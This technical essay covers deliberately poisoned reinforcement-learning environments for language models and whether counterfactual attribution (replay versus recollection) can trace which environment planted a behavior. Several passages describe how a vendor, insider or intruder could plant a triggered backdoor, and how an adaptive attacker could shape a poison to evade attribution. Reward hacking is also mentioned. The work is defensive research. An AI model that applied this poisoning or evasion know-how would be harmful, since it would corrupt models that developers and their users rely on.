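# Catching deliberately poisoned RL environments when counterfactual attribution has no single definition

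## How an RL environment can be poisoned, and what tracing it means

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. An RL environment is a set of tasks together with the program or model that does the scoring. Developers use environments to teach skills such as coding, mathematics and office work, and they buy many of them from outside companies. This gives someone the opportunity to poison an environment, which means deliberately altering it so that training on it teaches a behavior the developer does not want.

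A developer who later notices the behavior will want to know which environment caused it. The usual approach, called counterfactual attribution, is to compare the trained model with the model that would have resulted without a given piece of training data. In RL that comparison is ambiguous, because a model that had never trained in the environment would also have made different attempts in all the others. People disagree about whether this ambiguity matters when the environment was deliberately poisoned.

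### The training loop

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, describe some typical environments. In one, the model has to fix a bug in a code repository with a failing test suite, and the grader runs the tests. In another, the model builds a table in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution.

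In each training step, the training program draws a task and gives the prompt to the model, which produces a group of attempts, or rollouts. The rollouts differ because the model picks its words at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to them. Researchers call the model the policy when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A verifier then scores each rollout, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training program compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the model's weights based on the difference.

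A common version of the comparison belongs to an algorithm called GRPO. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, a paper on poisoning RL with automatically checkable rewards, write it as

A_i = (r_i − mean r) / std r

where r_i is the reward of rollout i, the mean and standard deviation run over the group, and A_i is the rollout's "advantage". The update makes a rollout with a positive advantage more probable and one with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of A_i.

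Suppose two rollouts pass in a group of eight, the group size Guo and colleagues used. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one rollout passes, its advantage is +2.65, which reinforces it more strongly. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. For this reason, several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed want the model to solve a new task at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts.

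The formula takes only scores as input. If a verifier gives higher scores to attempts that contain some unwanted behavior, training strengthens that behavior exactly as it would strengthen good algebra. The model does have to produce the behavior occasionally on its own, since the verifier can only reward attempts the model makes.

### Who supplies environments, and where an attacker could stand

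AI developers build some environments themselves and buy others from specialist start-ups and from older data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labeled data. Software firms help build environments around their own products, and there are also public collections, including a hub run by Prime Intellect. According to Barber and Denain, vendor contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. They also cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year.

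The trade has grown since then. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, which relays The Information's account of a financial document. That sum covers all of Mercor's work, not just environments. Some suppliers are tiny. Halluminate, a San Francisco start-up with nine employees, says that its annualized revenue is above $50 million and that four of the five large American labs with closed models are paying customers, as Inc. Russia reported. CIOL's *Scaler Cofounder Anshuman Singh Launches AI Startup Arcfront* (2026) reports that Arcfront, which made its work public only on November 20, 2026, claims to have built over 1,000 RL environments and to have four of the five leading labs as customers. These are the companies' own figures, but even if they are heavily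 inflated, they suggest that very few people may handle a new task before it is used to train a frontier model.

The products are also large and hard to inspect. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, drawing on The Atlantic, describes Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer that Turing made as a training environment, with financial records, performance reviews and office gossip. The same report describes a simulated lawsuit with more than 100 invented documents. A buyer would struggle to read all of this closely, let alone judge every way the scoring could go wrong.

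Vendors also resell their products, so a poison in one product could reach several developers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation of American vendors with Chinese customers, says that a second sale costs a vendor almost nothing, and that Chinese labs have reportedly bought exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI. Exclusive rights can cost four or five times as much. Nobody has published the size of this trade. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) explains that the circulating figure of $500 million a year covers data labeling in general.

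A poison here is a set of tasks, or a way of scoring them, that rewards an unwanted behavior. Someone who controls the whole environment can change either the tasks or the scoring. Guo and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who adds tasks to the training set but does not change the verifier. Their poison consists of 200 tasks, about 2% of the training data on average, chosen so that the ordinary verifier rewards harmful answers.

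The behavior the attacker plants is a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Backdoors appeal to attackers because the model acts normally the rest of the time. Banerjee, in an essay for a newsletter on compute policy, gives the example of a model that recognizes from context that it is working in a US government codebase and introduces subtle vulnerabilities.

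*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three positions an attacker might hold in the supply chain of AI agents. The attacker may supply training data, supply the base model from which the developer starts, or control only a web page or tool that an agent meets while it collects data. In the last case, the attacker needs no access to the developer's systems. The paper's experiments mostly concern supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies recorded examples instead of learning from scores, but the positions carry over to RL fairly directly. The attacker could also be an employee or contractor at a vendor, or an intruder who has broken into a vendor's systems.

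An intruder could plausibly poison an environment by breaking into its supplier. In spring 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library for connecting applications to AI services. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed it was among the thousands of companies affected. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), and had not resumed it by late July. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to hold up to four terabytes of stolen data, including source code. Nolan mentions no tampering with environments, but an intruder who can copy a supplier's source code may sometimes be able to change it.

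Faults also get into environments by accident. ChinaTalk mentions first versions of environments in which the grading rubric rewarded incorrect behavior, and Barber and Denain's interviewees say their main worry about quality is "reward hacking", where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. A deliberate fault can therefore look much like a careless one, and identifying the responsible environment does not show whether anyone meant harm.

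### Noticing, finding and repairing

A developer with a poisoned model has to notice the bad behavior, find the environment responsible, and repair the model. Attribution is only the second of these tasks. It cannot begin until someone has noticed the behavior, because investigators must know what the model does, on which inputs and how often, before they can ask whether the rate would have been lower without a certain environment.

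With a backdoor, noticing may be the hardest of these jobs. Boisvert and colleagues tried screening the training data, monitoring the agent's behavior with guardrail models, and inspecting the model's weights. These safeguards either failed to stop the attack or raised too many false alarms to be practical. The agents also kept doing well on ordinary tasks, so developers couldn't detect the backdoor from their performance there. A developer who never comes across the trigger has nothing to attribute, so a better definition of "cause" won't help.

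Discarding a poisoned environment after training does not change the model, and further training may not remove the backdoor. When Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored agent further with GRPO, rewarding it for completing ordinary tasks, it got better at the tasks but kept the backdoor. A developer who finds the source still learns what to leave out of the next run and has a reason to look closely at everything else from the same supplier.

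### Removal tests and inclusion tests

The most direct way to check a suspect environment is a removal test, in which the developer repeats the training without it and sees whether the behavior disappears. In an inclusion test, the developer trains a model on the suspect environment alone, or adds it to a base model's training, and sees whether the behavior appears.

Labs already do something similar for quality control. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese market for training data, says that model developers have started to run ablations on the data they buy, comparing training with and without some component, and to blacklist suppliers whose data is messy.

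Guo and colleagues in effect ran both tests, although they did so to measure an attack, not to trace one. They trained the same starting models on the poisoned tasks alone, on the clean tasks alone and on the mixture. The backdoor appeared in the models trained on the poisoned tasks or the mixture, while those trained on the clean tasks stayed close to where they had started. An investigator choosing between the two sets of tasks, with only the model from the mixed run, would have identified the poisoned set using either test.

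A real investigation would involve many more suspects, which makes cost a problem. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during RL training. At that rate, a run over 10,000 tasks costs $24 million. If those tasks come from 100 environments, leaving out each in turn would take 100 nearly full-length runs and cost about $2.4 billion. An inclusion test on a single environment of 200 tasks would cost about $480,000, which is one reason to start with that test when there is already a suspect.

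Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example, and they need no retraining. They use gradients from the trained model, roughly the direction in which each example pushes the weights, to predict how the model would change if one example counted for less. However, the standard versions assume that the other training data would have stayed the same.

### Why the model's own data complicate the question

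That assumption is harmless for a model that learns from a fixed collection of documents, because deleting one document does not change the others. In RL, the model generates its own training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) describes how each observation updates the learner and so alters the data it collects afterwards. Removing an environment therefore removes its rollouts and also changes the rollouts in every later environment.

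Suppose that training on environment A raises the probability of some shortcut from 1% to 20%. Nobody has tampered with a later environment, B, but its verifier accepts the shortcut as a success. A group of eight rollouts in B would contain the shortcut at least once about 83% of the time, compared with about 8% without A. B can then often reward a behavior that would otherwise have been rare there, and most of the rewarded examples may end up in B's records. A's direct effect is what its own rewarded rollouts taught the model, and its indirect effect is what the model went on to learn in B.

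Developers rely on the benign form of this. One person told Barber and Denain that a good mix includes some tasks the model cannot yet solve at all, because they become learnable later in training.

To estimate what would have happened without A, we therefore have to choose how to treat B's rollouts. Replay keeps the logged rollouts, while recollection generates new ones with the changed model. Rege constructs a case in which the two methods give answers with opposite signs.

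On one view, the choice of definition hardly matters for catching a saboteur. An attacker who supplies one environment controls only that environment, and wants the behavior to survive a lot of other training that the attacker cannot see. The dependable approach is to reward the behavior heavily in the attacker's own tasks. If the behavior is a backdoor, the trigger will normally be missing from the other environments, so the model will seldom show the behavior there and it won't be rewarded. Nearly all of the effect then comes directly from the poisoned environment. The behavior vanishes when that environment is removed, whether the later rollouts are kept as recorded or generated again. Investigators using different definitions might report different effect sizes, but they would all rank the same environment first, which is enough to identify the culprit.

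People who hold the opposing view assume an adaptive attacker who knows the developer's tracing method and designs the poison around it. A poisoned environment could make the behavior just common enough for honest environments to reward, as A does for B, without teaching all of it. Replay would keep the shortcuts in B's log and so leave much of the responsibility with B, whereas recollection would lead back to A. The outcome could also depend on the order of the training tasks, which makes any single retraining harder to interpret. People who hold this view are not much reassured if the definitions usually agree in ordinary training, because the attacker will look for cases where they disagree.

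## Theory: the different counterfactuals and when they agree

People who call attribution in RL "ill-defined" may mean any of three things. The first is that several definitions exist and can give different answers, as replay and recollection do. The second is that a single definition gives a random answer, because two runs on the same environments produce different models if they start from different seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). The third is that even a clear definition can depend on information that the logs of the original run do not contain.

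Retraining would solve some of these problems. A developer who retrains without the suspect environment, and lets the model generate new rollouts, can directly observe what the logs could not show. Averaging over several seeds reduces the randomness but takes more compute. The developer still has to choose a definition, because training on fresh rollouts measures re-collection and training on the stored ones measures replay. More runs can't settle that choice, which depends on how the developer plans to use the result.

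Researchers often make these complaints together. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, an early paper on attribution in online RL, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) pointed to the circular dependence between the model and its data. They warned that ignoring it could cause errors in the scores that "may compound exponentially over rounds", and they dismissed retraining because it takes too much compute. They therefore studied one round of training at a time. Within a round, the rollouts already exist, so replay and recollection coincide.

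Researchers who look beyond a single round have used both definitions. A workshop paper, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, measures the effect of leaving out a piece of data while later rollouts stay as recorded. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same group, lets the later rollouts change.

### Replay and recollection in symbols

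Rege describes training as a series of rounds, numbered 1 to T. At the start of round t the model is in state θ_t. It produces an interaction z_t, which for a language model would be a prompt, a rollout and a score. The probability of each possible interaction depends on θ_t. The model then learns from the interaction by an update rule U:

θ_{t+1} = U_t(θ_t, z_t, w_t)

The weight w_t is 1 in ordinary training. Setting it to 0 means that the interaction took place but the model learned nothing from it. A function F of the final state measures what the investigator wants to explain, such as how often the finished model shows some bad behavior.

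Suppose we set the weight of one event to 0 and hold everything up to that event as it happened. Let c be one possible course of the later rounds, and write

- Q(c) for the probability of c in ordinary training, and Q′(c) for its probability when the changed model generates the later data;
- F(c) for the final result when the ordinary model trains on c, and F′(c) for the result when the changed model trains on the same c.

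The replay effect is F′(c) − F(c), with c fixed at what the logs recorded. The recollection effect is ΣQ′(c)F′(c) − ΣQ(c)F(c), where the sums run over every possible c. Adding and subtracting ΣQ(c)F′(c) splits it into two parts:

recollection effect = ΣQ(c)[F′(c) − F(c)] + Σ[Q′(c) − Q(c)]F′(c)

The first sum is the replay effect, averaged over the data that ordinary training might have produced. The second corrects for the change in future data. Rege uses derivatives to prove the split for very small changes in the weight, but the algebra above also holds for complete deletion.

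If the model cannot influence its later data, as with a fixed collection of documents, Q′ equals Q and the correction is zero. The correction is also zero if every possible continuation leads to the same final result. It is large when deleting the event makes some continuations much more likely and those continuations lead to a different final result.

Rege also defines counterfactuals between average replay and full recollection. In these, the changed model influences its data for L more rounds, after which the data again follow the probabilities of ordinary training. Setting L to zero gives average replay, and setting it to its maximum gives full recollection. A developer could use a small L to approximate full recollection with less compute, and the error is exactly the part of the correction that comes from the rounds beyond L.

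### A case where the two have opposite signs

Rege uses a two-armed bandit to show how much the definitions can differ. In this toy problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between two options, or arms, each of which gives a reward with a fixed probability. The policy is a single number p, the probability of choosing arm 1. Learning changes the log-odds of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), only after a rewarded pull. A rewarded pull of arm 1 raises the log-odds by η/p, and a rewarded pull of arm 0 lowers them by η/(1 − p), where η is the learning rate. Dividing by the probability of the chosen arm gives more weight to rewards from unlikely choices.

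The learner starts at p = 0.25. In the first round it pulls arm 1 and gets a reward, which moves p to exactly 0.5 at a learning rate of (ln 3)/4, about 0.27. In the second round the learning rate is 2, arm 1 always pays, and arm 0 pays 95% of the time. We want to explain the final value of p. If we delete the first event, the learner enters the second round with p still at 0.25.

| Second round | Chance with the first event | Chance without it | Final p with the first event | Final p without it |
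|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, rewarded | 50% | 25% | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Arm 0, rewarded | 47.5% | 71.25% | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Arm 0, not rewarded | 2.5% | 3.75% | 0.500 | 0.250 |

With the first event, the average final p is 0.512. Replay keeps the original chances and changes only the final values, which gives 0.516, so by that measure the event slightly lowered the learner's final preference for arm 1. Recollection also changes the chances and gives 0.275, which implies that the event raised the preference a lot. In the decomposition, deleting the event has an average replay effect of +0.004 and a future-data correction of −0.241, for a total of −0.237.

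The small replay effect comes from overshooting: a learner that is less likely to choose arm 1 gets a larger update when arm 1 gives a reward. The large correction arises because the first reward made the learner more likely to try arm 1 again, and the arm it tries in the second round largely determines where it ends up.

Rege's figures are derivatives, which measure the effect of giving the event slightly more weight, so their signs are flipped. At these settings, average replay is about −0.012 and recollection about +0.246. The paper's main text gives a different explanation of why the two differ in sign, in which the learner pulls the worse arm, gets no reward and therefore shifts to the better one. That cannot be right, because under the paper's own update rule a reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged. The appendix proof uses a rewarded pull, as here.

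The example shows that the two definitions can disagree even about direction, but not that they often do. A single reward in the second round takes the learner from 50% to 98%. The proof needs a learning rate above 1 in that round, and nobody trains a language model in steps that large.

### What the logs can and cannot show

Rege proves that an investigator cannot, in general, get the recollection effect from the logs, even if they know the probability of every possible log and the result of every possible replay.

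The proof uses a second toy problem with two rounds. The first round always produces the same event. The learner is then in state 0 if the event counts in full and in state −1 if we delete it. The second round is a coin toss that lands on 0 or 1, and that number is the final result. The coin lands on 1 with probability σ(γθ), where θ is the learner's state, γ is a fixed property of the environment, and σ is the logistic function, so σ(0) = 1/2.

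In ordinary training θ is 0, so the coin is fair whatever γ is. Replay keeps the recorded toss, so deleting the event never changes the result. All environments of this kind therefore produce the same logs and the same replays. But if γ is 3, deleting the event and tossing again lowers the chance of a 1 from 50% to about 5%, and if γ is −3, it raises the chance to about 95%. γ can't be inferred from the logs, because θ was always 0 when the coin was tossed.

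The logs are enough, in principle, if the learner affects later data only through its actions. The tasks and the scores may depend on what happened before, but not on the learner's internal state in some further, unknown way. The investigator can then reweight each logged continuation by

Λ = product over later rounds of (changed policy's probability of the logged action) / (original policy's probability of it)

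and average F over the reweighted logs. The original policy must also have had some chance of producing anything the changed policy would produce.

RL on a fixed list of tasks with a fixed verifier seems to meet these conditions, since the developer can compute the probability of any rollout under any version of the model. A curriculum that secretly tests the current model to choose tasks would not meet them unless the developer knew the rule for choosing tasks. An outside vendor who hosts the environment could run such a curriculum without telling anyone.

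Even in the favorable case, the method may have little practical use. Rege's result assumes that we know the whole distribution of logs that repeated training would produce, but a developer normally has one log. The weights can also become extreme. If the changed model would give each of 1,000 logged rollouts a 1% lower probability, the weight on the whole log is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. An average that uses such weights depends almost entirely on a few unusual logs. Retraining avoids this problem by producing the missing data.

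### Why small steps help, and for how long

Rege also shows that, for the bandit, the gap between average replay and recollection is of order η² if the learning rate η is small and the policy never gets too close to 0 or 1. Halving the learning rate cuts the gap to about a quarter but typically only halves the replay effect.

The appendix gives the bound in full. For a constant learning rate and n later rounds it comes to

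gap ≤ L n² η² / (16c³)

where L is the steepest slope of F and c is the lowest probability that the policy ever gives to either arm. Take L = 1, c = 0.25 and η = 0.01. The replay effect of an event can then be at most 0.01. With one later round the bound on the gap is 0.0004, which is negligible by comparison. With five later rounds it is 0.01, as large as the largest possible replay effect, and with 1,000 it is 400. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of rounds leaves the bound unchanged, so a developer who takes smaller steps but trains for longer gains no assurance from it.

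The bound is larger for rare behavior because of the c³. If c is 0.01, the bound is already 6.25 after a single later round. A behavior that a poisoned environment teaches from scratch starts out rare almost by definition. This doesn't prove that the true gap is large, because the bound may be very loose and concerns a bandit. But knowing that the gap is of order η² gives little assurance that it stays small over a long training run.

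Liu and colleagues derive a bound that grows more slowly. They compare the influence that travels through changed rollouts with the influence that travels through the weight updates alone, and find that over H later rounds the relative gap is at most

e^α H^α − 1

where α depends on the learning rate, the size of the gradients and how sharply the data respond to the policy. For H = 1,000 this is about 8% if α is 0.01, but about 120% if α is 0.1. The theorem assumes a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds since the event, and the paper leaves open when the sampling effect becomes dominant. How large the gap is in practice is a matter for measurement.

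### From one event to a whole environment

All these results concern a single event at a particular point in a particular run. A developer who suspects a vendor can intervene more simply by leaving out the whole environment before training begins. Then there is no history to hold fixed, and it no longer matters which rollout had which effect.

Let B(S, r) be how often the finished model shows the behavior after training on the set of environments S with seed r. The effect of environment e is

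Δ(e) = average over r of B(S, r) − average over r of B(S without e, r)

Both averages describe a procedure that the developer could carry out. In this sense Δ is as well defined as the effect of a drug in a randomized trial, even though each patient would have lived differently without the treatment. The definition is a form of recollection, since each run generates its own rollouts. It also fits the decision whether to drop the environment from the next run, because that run will generate fresh rollouts.

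Replay can also be applied to a whole environment, by removing its rollouts from the log and training on the rest exactly as recorded. The result describes a run that would never have happened, in which the model learns from attempts it might not have made, but it can still be a low-compute approximation to Δ. Rege's notation covers this case, since we can set the weight to 0 in every round that uses the environment, and the decomposition then works as before. The impossibility result also carries over, because an environment may contain just one event, so the logs are still insufficient, although changing the unit does give retraining a clear target.

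A smaller ambiguity is what replaces the removed environment. The developer can shorten the run or fill the gap with more of everything else, and the choice can affect the answer. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, faced this problem when they trained small language models on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. Removing some of the web text raised the share of arithmetic from 50% to 57%, and the model then solved 15 more test problems out of 200. The model might have improved because the removed text was harmful or just because the share of arithmetic was larger. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen blocks of text. The same control is sensible for environments.

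Some RL researchers already treat the whole source as the unit of attribution. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) traces training problems back to their original sources and trains one model per source, each from the same base model. The paper's stated reason is that a single sample's effect is too entangled with the rest of the training data to isolate. Training one model per source is an inclusion test, which can disagree with a removal test when several environments act together.

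Lee and colleagues also provide direct evidence that attribution is steadier for groups than for single items. They scored individual blocks of training text for their effect on the model's arithmetic, then repeated the scoring with other seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The new rankings were almost uncorrelated with the old ones (−0.01 to +0.09), but the patterns for whole families of data recurred. They also deleted whole families and retrained, using three seeds each time. The model solved none of the 200 test problems without worked examples and 139 without code traces, compared with 148 after random deletion.

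The worked examples had the same format as the test, which helps explain why the result was so dramatic. This was also supervised training, where replay and recollection agree, so the study is evidence about the randomness of attribution, not about which of the two to use. Still, a poisoned environment is much more like a family than a block, because its tasks all push the model in the same direction. Someone deciding whether to discard the environment has little need to know which of its rollouts happened to matter most in one run.

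### How much of the answer depends on the seed

Averaging over seeds makes the effect well defined, but estimating it may take many runs. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that the true effect of removing an example varies between runs even in supervised learning, because of random starting weights and data order. RL adds randomness from the rollouts, which compounds because a lucky early success changes what the model samples next.

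Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, shows how much results can vary between seeds. The experiment used RL to strengthen a planted behavior, answering one nonsense word with another, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Three runs that differed only in their seed produced models that did this on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. In a closely matched setup, removing the responsible rollouts and retraining lowered the rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect. The size of the drop varied by more than a factor of two, but the rate fell with every seed, so an investigator who only had to identify the source of the behavior would have been right with any of the three.

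Two studies of reward hacking have adjusted their methods to this kind of variation. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that when a model starts reward hacking differs substantially between repeated runs, so they predict a distribution of starting points instead of a single step. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses four or five RL runs for each condition.

An investigator needs more runs when the effect is small relative to the noise, and halving the effect roughly quadruples the number. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of a 35-billion-parameter model, estimates that establishing a 6.3-point difference in accuracy would take about 11 seeds per condition, and a 3.2-point difference about 40. The noise also depends on what is being measured. Across the same three seeds, the model always reasoned in Greek, as intended, but it failed to give an answer in the required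 form in 3% to 41% of cases, depending on the seed.

The rates of Nautiyal's three models have a standard deviation of 30 points. With that spread, the standard sample-size formula gives about three runs with the poison and three without to detect an effect of 70 points, the average strength of the planted behavior. Detecting an effect of 10 points would take about 140 of each. These figures are rough because three seeds are too few to estimate the spread well. At the $24 million estimated earlier for a run over 10,000 tasks, six runs would cost $144 million, and 280 would be unaffordable. The randomness is therefore manageable when the poison is strong, but it makes a weak poison nearly impossible to detect this way.

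Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the randomness in training as part of what attribution should explain. They view training as drawing a model at random from a distribution, and a piece of data matters if removing it changes that distribution. They write that the standard method of leaving out one example "is not broken, just noisy". Removing a single example barely shifts the distribution, so seeing the shift takes a great many runs.

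Their approach reintroduces a choice of definition, because a distribution can change in more than one way. They consider the change in the mean, the change in the variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. In a small regression problem, the data point with the most influence on the mean was not the one with the most influence by Wasserstein distance. Removing the point with the most influence by Wasserstein distance changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions far less certain.

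The choice of summary could matter for a poison. Suppose one environment gives the model a backdoor that always works, but only in one training run out of ten, and another makes the model misbehave 10% of the time in every run. Both raise the average rate of misbehavior by 10 points. A developer who fears a reliable backdoor will care much more about the first environment, and should compare how often the rate passes some alarming level instead of comparing averages. The right summary depends on which outcome the developer fears, which the developer can decide before the first run.

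Averages also don't show whether the environment caused a particular model to misbehave. If 90% of models turn out bad with the environment and 30% without it, then at least 60 of every 90 bad models would have been fine without it, but we cannot be sure about any one of them. *MAGIC* (2025) addresses the single-run question by fixing every random choice so that only the data varies. Lee and colleagues compared this method's predictions with actual retraining and found them very accurate over stretches of 100 steps, but barely better than chance over a complete run.

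Fixing the seed also helps less in RL, because once the model's probabilities have shifted, the same random numbers pick different words and the two runs diverge. The question about a particular model might matter in a lawsuit against a vendor, but a developer deciding what to leave out of the next run doesn't need to answer it.

### When two definitions must name the same environment

A short calculation gives a condition under which two definitions must rank the same environment first, even if they give different sizes for its effect.

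Suppose two definitions both score every environment, and that for each environment the scores differ by at most G. Under one definition the poisoned environment scores D and no other environment scores above d. Under the other definition, the poisoned environment then scores at least D − G, and no other scores above d + G. The poison is therefore sure to come first under both if D − G is greater than d + G, which is to say if

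D − d > 2G

*Data Banzhaf* (2022) uses a related idea, the "safety margin", which is how much noise a way of valuing data can tolerate before it puts two items in the wrong order. The condition here allows for disagreement over what to measure, but an investigator also faces noise in the measurements. If the measured scores may also be off by up to E, the condition becomes D − d > 2(G + E).

Suppose a blatant poison raises the rate of some bad behavior by 60 percentage points, while every other environment raises it by at most 5. If the definitions differ by up to 10 points, the condition requires a lead of 20 points, and the poison leads by at least 55. In the worst case, the other definition gives the poison 50 points and the next-highest environment 15. Even if every score also had a measurement error of 15 points, the required lead would be 50 points, still below 55.

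In the earlier example, environment A makes a shortcut just common enough for an honest environment B to reward. Suppose the finished model uses the shortcut 90% of the time, and that in fresh runs this would fall to 5% without A and to 20% without B. Recollection then gives A a score of 85 points and B a score of 70. (These add up to more than 90 because the shortcut depends on both environments.) In a replay without A, the log still contains all the shortcuts that B rewarded. If training on them still brings the rate to 80%, replay gives A a score of only 10 points. B's score stays at 70, so the honest environment now ranks first. The ranking reverses because A's score differs by 75 points between the two definitions, which is more than its 15-point lead under recollection.

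If the condition fails, the definitions could disagree, but they don't necessarily. The condition can also be made less strict, because the gap between definitions need not be the same for the poisoned environment as for the other environments. If the definitions differ by at most G_p for the poisoned environment and by at most G_o for any other, it is enough that D − d > G_p + G_o.

Rege's analysis of single events suggests that these gaps are large only if the change persists through later updates, alters the data the model goes on to generate, and thereby changes the final result. If any of these conditions fails, the gap is zero. Longer training gives all three more opportunity to occur, especially if each update amplifies earlier differences instead of damping them.

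GRPO can widen the gaps further, since it learns nothing from a group until at least one rollout succeeds. Other sharp thresholds can have a similar effect. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models RL with an unreliable verifier and finds that wrong answers die out if the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and take over otherwise. When the rewards for a behavior are close to such a threshold across a mix of environments, removing one environment could change the outcome of a run with fresh rollouts but have little effect on a replay.

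The gap G_p should be small for a backdoor whose trigger appears only in the attacker's own tasks. An attacker who wants a large gap has to use a trigger that also appears in honest environments and rely on those environments to help train the behavior, which requires predicting how other companies' verifiers will score it.

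## Measurements: how far the definitions diverge in ordinary RL

The direct way to measure the gap between replay and recollection is to delete some training data, retrain once on the recorded rollouts and once on fresh ones, and compare the two models. Nobody appears to have published that comparison for a language model. Most of the evidence comes from methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of a deletion. Researchers have checked some of these estimates against retraining, mainly on small simulated robots and games.

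### Scores within a single round

Hu and colleagues worked with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older relative of GRPO. In each round, PPO collects a batch of data and then makes a series of small updates on it. In a game, each record in the batch holds a situation, the action the policy took, the reward, and an estimate of the action's advantage over the policy's usual choice. For a language model, a record is a prompt with a complete response.

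To score a record z, they choose a target f, which is a number that depends on the policy's weights θ. The score is

I(z) = Σ_j ∇f(θ_j) · ∇L(θ_j, z)

where L is the objective that PPO increases, and the sum runs over the updates j that used the record. ∇L is the direction in which the record pushed the weights, and ∇f is the direction that raises the target fastest. A positive score means that the two roughly agree, so the record helped to raise f. The approach comes from TracIn, an earlier method for supervised learning.

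They used two targets. The first is the log-probability of a certain action in a certain situation, which they used to explain a behavior. The second is a stand-in for total reward that weights each action's log-probability by its estimated advantage, which they used to find records that help or harm learning in general. The most harmful records had badly wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid, these records included poor moves that the training program had credited as good ones.

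Hu and colleagues then discarded records with negative scores before each round's updates. Depending on the task, training needed 20 to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO, while discarding random records made training worse. They also trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to produce less toxic text, and discarding about half of its data cut the running time to roughly a quarter.

These gains show that the scores contain useful information, but a filter can work well without being accurate about any particular record. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their score has no clear counterfactual meaning. The score also measures effects only within the round, so it leaves out the record's later effects through the weights or new rollouts.

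One of their experiments suggests why this matters for tracing. In a driving simulation, they tracked which records most increased the policy's tendency to slow down behind another car. Early in training, these were simply records in which slowing down had a positive advantage. Later, they came mostly from similar traffic situations. Once the policy had learned the behavior, nearly all scores were close to zero and mostly noise. An investigator who noticed a behavior only after it was well established, and examined only the latest training round, might not find the records that caused it.

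More recent work on language models mostly takes the same short-term view. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, compared each rollout's gradient with the gradient from a set of human-preferred solutions, and discarded rollouts whose gradients pointed the other way. This improved on PPO in nearly all of their reasoning tests. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, dropped the reference set and compared each rollout with the average of its own small batch, on the assumption that most of the batch pushes in a useful direction. Their score isn't tied to a particular behavior, so it can help to clean training data but cannot show where a given behavior came from.

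### Following a record through later rounds

Liu and colleagues follow a record's influence through later rounds and split it into two parts. The record has an optimization effect by changing the weights from which later updates start, and a sampling effect by changing the rollouts that the policy later generates.

They imagine giving the record slightly less weight in one update, and write Δ for the resulting change in the policy's weights, per unit of weight removed. At that update

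Δ = (η/b) ∇ℓ(θ, z)

where ℓ is the loss, η the learning rate and b the number of records in the update's batch. This is the record's own push, taken back. At each later update, Δ becomes

Δ_new = A Δ_old + B Δ_start

where Δ_old is the change just before the update, and Δ_start is the change at the start of the current round, when the policy generated that round's data. The two matrices are

A = I − (η/b) Σ ∇²ℓ(x)

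B = −(η/b) Σ ∇ℓ(x) ∇log P(x)ᵀ

with sums over the records x in the batch. P(x) is the probability that the policy generates x.

A accounts for the optimization effect, which is that the same batch produces a slightly different update when the weights are slightly different. B accounts for the sampling effect, which is that a slightly different policy would have generated some records more often and others less often, so their gradients should count for more or less. B is zero in the record's own round because the rollouts already exist. After the last update, multiplying Δ by ∇f estimates the effect on the target. The result estimates replay if B is set to zero throughout, and recollection if B is kept.

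How long one follows a record's effect can matter even more than the choice of counterfactual. In LunarLander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues removed single records and measured the effect over different numbers of rounds. Some records that helped to stabilize the lander looked harmful at first but improved the policy in the long run. Others looked helpful at first but made the policy worse in the long run. One-round scores also tended to overvalue records from late in an episode. A developer who wants to explain the finished model's behavior therefore needs to measure effects over many rounds, whichever counterfactual they choose.

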